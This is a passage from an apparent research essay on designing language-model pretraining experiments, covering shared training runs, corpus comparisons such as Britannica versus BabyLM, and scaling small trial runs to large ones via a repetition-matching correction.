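Several such edits can share one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *TRAIN ONCE, ANSWER ALL*, ran ten experiments at once while training models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the data. Five of them replicated the basic results of earlier studies on memorization, data poisoning and related subjects. The researchers also tested for interference between experiments by continuing to train existing checkpoints, and found very little.

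Researchers could test the effect of subword splitting by changing how several hundred randomly chosen words are split and comparing them with other words in the same model. Both groups would then share the same architecture, optimizer and seed. Comparing mixtures requires separate runs, because each run has only one mixture and it affects every word.

### Two corpora with little in common

Most of DataDecide's 25 corpora resemble one another. Sixteen consist entirely of filtered web pages, and many of those are selections from the same collection. A high corpus ratio would be strong evidence for the data hypothesis, since even modest differences in text would have had an effect. A low ratio would be harder to interpret, because the mixtures behind Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5 may differ far more than these corpora do.

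A second collection, LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, covers eight datasets, including the multilingual CommonCorpus, with models of 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters that all use the same tokenizer. It shares C4 and DCLM-Baseline with DataDecide but uses a different training setup. If models trained on those two corpora differed in the same way in both collections, the difference would be less likely to depend on one team's settings.

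In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) drew a much sharper contrast, comparing the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the BabyLM corpus, which contains speech to children, dialogue and simple encyclopedia articles. The average document has about 1,080 words in *Britannica* and fewer than nine in BabyLM. They trained matching models on 10 million and 37 million words from each corpus, with two seeds.

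In all 20 matched comparisons, the BabyLM model was better at recognizing grammatical sentences, while in 18 of the 20 the *Britannica* model was better at keeping track of objects that a text describes as moving between boxes. The second result varied more with the random seed. For the smallest models, trained on 10 million words without distillation, *Britannica* led by 3 points with one seed and trailed by 6 with the other.

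Vaira and colleagues measured skills rather than representations. They trained a separate tokenizer on each corpus, so the models have different vocabularies, and BabyLM yielded 1.37 times as many tokens for the same number of words. The contrast in skills remained when the BabyLM models were limited to the same amount of training. For a subword test, the design would need one change, a shared tokenizer, so that researchers could compare the same words and pieces across models. The smallest models took less than an hour each to train on a single graphics card, so ten seeds per corpus would take less than a day.

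### From small runs to large ones

Small models may not predict how large ones behave. When DataDecide compared pairs of corpora, the one that produced higher benchmark scores at 150 million parameters also did so at a billion about 80% of the time. Researchers would have to check separately whether the subword curves of small models predict those of large ones. The largest DataDecide models were trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 2,000 for Llama 3 8B.

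Mixture experiments have another problem, which Zhou and colleagues call repetition mismatch. If a full run makes ten passes over an encyclopedia of 10 billion tokens, a trial run with the same mixture but one-sixteenth the length completes less than two-thirds of one pass. The trial can't reveal any effect of seeing the same articles ten times.

The remedy is to shrink the encyclopedia by the same factor as the run:

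passes = (total tokens / 16) × share / (encyclopedia size / 16) = total tokens × share / encyclopedia size

With 625 million encyclopedia tokens, the trial run again makes ten passes. Zhou and colleagues tested this correction on a 1.17-billion-parameter model by looking for the best blend of web text and a small set of Wikipedia articles. In a trial about one-sixteenth the length of the full run, the estimate of the best share was off by 85 percentage points without the correction and by 10 with it. For a 30-million-parameter model, however, the correction increased the error from 25 points to 55.

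These errors concern the mixture that best predicts held-out text, so the effect on internal representations could be larger or smaller. The trial and full runs also used models of the same size, so matching the number of passes helps a researcher predict a long run from a short one. It can't show that a model with 150 million parameters will combine word-pieces in the same way as one with 8 billion.
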